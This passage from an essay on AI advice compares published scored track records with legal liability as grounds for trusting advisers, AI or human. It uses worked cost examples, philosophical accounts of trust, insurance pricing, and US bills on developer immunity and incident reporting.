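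A more direct problem with using good records to argue for abolishing liability is that advisers earned those records while liability was in force. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* points out that heavy penalties can deter even people who are quite inclined to do wrong. A consultant's clean record may therefore show only that the consultant was afraid of being sued. An AI system has no such fear, but the company behind it does, and that may be why the company tested the system thoroughly. The record can't show how much testing the company would do if nobody could sue.

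### The two compared

The table compares what each method can do for someone who relies on advice.

| | Scored record | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | Every miss on a scored question, even if it harmed nobody | Harmful errors that a victim can trace and thinks worth a claim |
| How soon | When the question settles | After the harm, often by years |
| What someone must prove | What happened | The harm, its cause and usually some fault or defect |
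| Who pays the victim | Nobody | The adviser, its company or an insurer, if the claim succeeds |
| Rare disasters | Usually shows nothing until the first one | Can deter before the first one, if the company could afford to pay |
| Harm nobody thought to measure | Misses it | Can respond if a victim brings evidence |

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent disasters that would cost more than it can pay. A company worth $100 million can lose no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $100 million one. For the larger disaster, though, a scored record is an even weaker ground for trust than liability.

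### A thousand firms and two advisers

Suppose 1,000 firms each follow one recommendation a year from one of two advisers, and every failed recommendation costs $100,000. One adviser's recommendations fail 10% of the time and the other's fail 20%. Firms can't tell the advisers apart, so half go to each, and 150 recommendations fail each year.

Publishing scored records leads 80% of the firms to choose the better adviser. Liability instead makes both advisers more careful, which cuts each one's failure rate by a tenth. A third of the firms that suffer a failure sue and recover their whole loss. Legal costs equal the amount recovered, a slightly lower ratio than Polinsky and Shavell's.

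| | Neither | Record only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 150 | 120 | 135 | 108 |
| Total loss | $15m | $12m | $13.5m | $10.8m |
| Firms repaid | 0 | 0 | 45 | 36 |
| Loss left with the firms | $15m | $12m | $9m | $7.2m |
| Legal costs | $0 | $0 | $4.5m | $3.6m |

The record prevents $3 million of loss, compared with $1.5 million for liability, and costs nothing in legal fees. But 120 firms still lose $100,000 each, with nobody to compensate them. With liability alone there are more failures, but 45 firms get their money back. Adding liability to the record prevents another $1.2 million of loss and repays 36 firms, but it costs $3.6 million in legal fees, which is a poor bargain unless repaying those firms is worth something in itself.

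The result depends on how many firms use the record. If fewer than 65% chose the better adviser, liability would prevent more loss than the record. As earlier sections showed, clients often ignore even free records. The result also depends on how much more careful liability makes advisers. The assumed 10% is generous compared with the studies of aircraft and cars, but those studies are not about advice.

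### Relying on an adviser and trusting one

Some philosophers would say that this whole calculation concerns reliance rather than trust, a distinction Annette Baier made in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her account, people who trust someone also count on that person's goodwill towards them, and so they can feel betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his punctual walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

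Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI. Ryan argues that AI systems lack the feelings that some accounts of trust require and can't take responsibility in the way that others require. People can have good evidence that a system will perform well, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust. On that view, even a perfect record would only justify relying on an AI adviser, much as Kant's neighbors relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

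The pump maker might answer that it needs only reliance, because it wants castings on Friday and doesn't care whether the adviser wishes it well. Baier's distinction also counts against liability, at least if liability works by frightening people. Baier thought something was wrong with a trusting relationship if one side kept it going by threats. A firm that believes its consultant only because the consultant fears a lawsuit is relying on that fear rather than trusting the consultant.

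A better version of the objection concerns what happens after a failure. Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a process with three stages: someone gives an account of what they did, the other side questions it, and a judgment follows, which may lead to a penalty or a remedy. A scored record serves the first stage very well, but it can't answer the pump maker's questions about why the adviser preferred this foundry, and it provides no apology, payment or promise to change.

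Goldberg and Zipursky think someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whether or not this improves safety. They object that Polinsky and Shavell never mention this principle. Polinsky and Shavell do say they leave fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions, and a larger or more accurate record wouldn't settle their disagreement.

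Someone other than the adviser can answer for a failure, however. DeBardeleben observes that confidence in a doctor is partly confidence in the hospital and the profession, with the law behind both. Similarly, the pump maker could rely on an AI system because of its record, and trust the company that runs the system or the pump maker's own purchasing manager to put things right. This seems sensible, but it works only if the law or a contract makes one of them answerable.

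### Insurance and courts

Insurance is the simplest way to join a record to compensation. In the example with two advisers, an insurer would have to charge about $10,000 to cover a client of the better one and $20,000 to cover a client of the worse one, before expenses. Suppose the better adviser's fee is $10,000 and the worse one's is $5,000. A client who sees only the fees will pick the worse adviser. With insurance included, the better adviser costs $20,000 and the worse one $25,000, so the client will pick the better one without looking at a record.

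Liability makes sellers add the cost of expected harm to their prices, a benefit that Polinsky and Shavell call price-signalling. Scored records can offer the same benefit. Either way, somebody has to estimate the risk, and an insurer that ignores an adviser's record will lose money. This partly answers Hanson's complaint that audiences don't care about track records, because one insurer can read the records for thousands of clients.

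An insurer also needs a way to treat short records. A common method is to take a weighted average of the adviser's own failure rate and the average for the trade, giving the adviser's own rate the weight

n / (n + k),

where n is the number of cases and k depends on how much advisers differ and how much luck affects their results. Suppose k is 100, the trade's failure rate is 15%, and a new AI version has failed in 5% of its first 50 or so cases. Its own rate gets a weight of one third, so the insurer assumes a failure rate of about 11.7%. If the version keeps up the same rate for 900 cases, the weight rises to 90% and the assumed rate falls to 6%.

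Insurers have most trouble with failures that hit every client at once. If one fault in a popular AI adviser costs 1,000 clients $100,000 each, the insurer owes $100 million in the same month. It may refuse to cover this risk or charge much more for it, however good the adviser's record is.

Courts can use scored records too. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a scientific technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence based on it. A similar figure would help a court decide whether an adviser had been careless. One late delivery doesn't suggest that a well-calibrated consultant was at fault. But if foundries that the consultant rates as 85% likely to deliver on time do so only 60% of the time, and the consultant knew this, the client has a strong case. If records helped courts make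 fewer mistakes, clients could also rely on shorter boycotts, by the logic of Ganuza and colleagues' model.

But the court would need the adviser's error rate for the kind of question that led to the lawsuit, which may be much higher than the adviser's average.

The law can also protect the record itself by penalizing tampering. Suppose a consultant would earn an extra $50,000 by deleting failures, and auditors check one record in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $500,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Tampering should be easier to prove than most claims about bad advice, because the client only has to compare the published list with the forecasts the consultant originally lodged, and doesn't have to show that a recommendation caused a loss.

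### Trading openness for immunity

Several American bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits in exchange for information. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Senate, covers AI systems that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from claims over a system's errors if it published, among other things, the system's performance measures, testing methods and known weaknesses. It would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new fault. The immunity would not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

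The injured client would still have someone to sue. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) explained that professionals would have to check the system's output and take responsibility for their advice. That may be hard on a doctor who has no practical way to find an error in the output. The published document also provides much less than a scored track record, because the developer chooses the tests and nothing requires the developer to list real cases with their outcomes.

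Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a 2026 bill, applies to much larger disasters. It would protect developers from liability when their most powerful models contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety plan and a summary of its test results. The bill has no provision for compensating victims.

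This seems to be the wrong place to give up liability. Disasters on that scale are too rare for any record to measure, and most of the victims would probably be strangers, for whom even Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and that experts thought it unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would set up incident reporting and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

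The law could keep liability but make it depend on openness, which would be a milder change than replacing liability with a scored record. Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues (2016) argue in *Product liability should reward firm transparency* that the legal standard should take account of how much safety information a firm publishes, even when that is not evidence of whether the product was defective. They intend this to encourage firms to provide better products. For AI advisers, a court could demand less proof of care from a provider with a complete public record than from one that had published nothing.

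### Reporting incidents

California and New York require reports of serious incidents without offering immunity. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours. The New York law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone may not deter it from hiding an embarrassing failure.

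These duties would do little for the pump maker directly, because a late delivery is far less serious than a critical safety incident. They are useful for rare, serious failures, which a scored record handles badly. The state learns of an incident within days, while a lawsuit over the same event might take years and end in a secret settlement. If officials pass on what they learn, other developers can fix the same fault before it harms anyone else.

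However, a list of incidents is not enough to score a developer's track record. If one developer reports three incidents and another reports one, the first may have a more dangerous model, more users or more honest staff. To calculate a failure rate, officials would need to know how much people used each model and have a way to find unreported incidents. Independent audits could help with both. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028 under a different law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to do so.
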